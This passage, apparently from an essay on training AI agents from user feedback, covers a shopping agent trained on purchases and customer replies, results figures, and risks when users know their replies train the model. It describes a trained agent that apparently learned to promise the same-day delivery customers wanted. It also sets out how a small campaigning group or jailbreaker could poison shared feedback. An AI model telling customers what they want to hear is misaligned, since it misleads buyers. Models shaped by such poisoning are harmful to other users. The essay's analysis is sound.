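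In the first of two training stages, the researchers took about 6,300 conversations that ended in a purchase and rewarded the agent for ranking the purchased product highly. The agent earned 1 point for ranking it first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, with the reward continuing to shrink down to tenth place and no reward below that. In the second stage, a language model searched other conversations for replies that showed how an answer could have been better, and the agent learned from these by self-distillation.

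The language model found 8,249 useful replies. In 5,413 of them, the customer supplied a requirement that the agent could have worked out from her profile, the context or common sense. Another 1,987 were plain rejections, 673 were complaints that the agent had ignored something the customer had said, and 176 were comparisons between products. So most of the useful feedback came from customers who were trying to shop, not to assess the agent.

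| | Original agent | After purchases | After purchases and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the purchased product first | 27% | 41% | 42% |
| Resolved the problem in the next reply | 55% | 57% | 60% |

Purchases mostly improved the rankings, while replies mostly improved the answers. Both tests replayed old logs, and the ranking test included only people who had bought something. Neither test shows whether the new agent would sell more or make customers happier with what they bought.

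The second row depends on a language model's judgement, and one example is a reason to treat that judgement with caution. A customer wanted clothes "that can be delivered today", and the original agent offered sets from NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY, among others, all marked for next-day delivery. The trained agent also recommended sets from both brands but promised same-day delivery, and the judge counted the problem as solved. If these were the same products, the agent had learned to promise the delivery date the customer wanted.

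The customer in that example neither replied nor bought anything, and Zhang and colleagues treated this as a complete rejection. They may well be right, given the delivery dates. But she could also have found the clothes elsewhere or run out of time, and the example of the robot vacuum's owner showed how quickly a learner goes wrong when it treats every silence as a decision.

### When users know that their replies train the model

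These methods mostly rely on people who are thinking about their task rather than about training. There is little direct evidence on what happens when users know that their behaviour trains the model, but their incentives depend a good deal on whose model it is.

If a user's replies train only her own assistant, she is in much the same position as the cook with a robot. Taking a minute to explain what was wrong saves her time next week, so she has a reason to teach, and the assistance game is a reasonable description of the interaction. OpenAI promised a similar feature after the GPT-4o update, which would let users give real-time feedback to influence their own conversations.

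A user has much less reason to put effort into her replies if they train a model she shares with everyone else. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and one person's thumbs-up would make no noticeable difference to the answers she gets. Those who still make an effort are likely to have a strong motive, and some of them will want something that other users don't.

A small group can have a large effect because so few people press the button. Suppose ordinary users give a thumbs-up to 10% of good answers and 2% of bad ones. If 1% of users start to campaign for a particular kind of bad answer and give it a thumbs-up every time, the thumbs-up rate for those answers rises from 2% to almost 3%, and the campaigners supply about a third of the total. Copying and buying are harder to exploit if most people do them anyway, but a determined group can still fake clicks.

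Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the same concern about conversations. Their method can't distinguish honest feedback from a user's attempt to steer the model by gradually rewarding evasive or harmful answers. They suggest that the prompt in step 2, which presents the reply as a hint, could also include principles for interpreting it. A model could then discount a jailbreaker's praise while still learning from a complaint about tone. The principles would be a written theory of why users give the feedback they do, and developers would need to test it on real users.

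Kleine Buening and colleagues also call for transparency and consent when developers train on conversations. Telling people will probably change some of the behaviour that developers want to record. A user who knows that copying counts as approval may hesitate to copy a bad answer, or may stop confiding in the chatbot. A reward model fitted to earlier logs would then misinterpret her copying and her silence, because the people in those logs didn't think anyone was learning from them.
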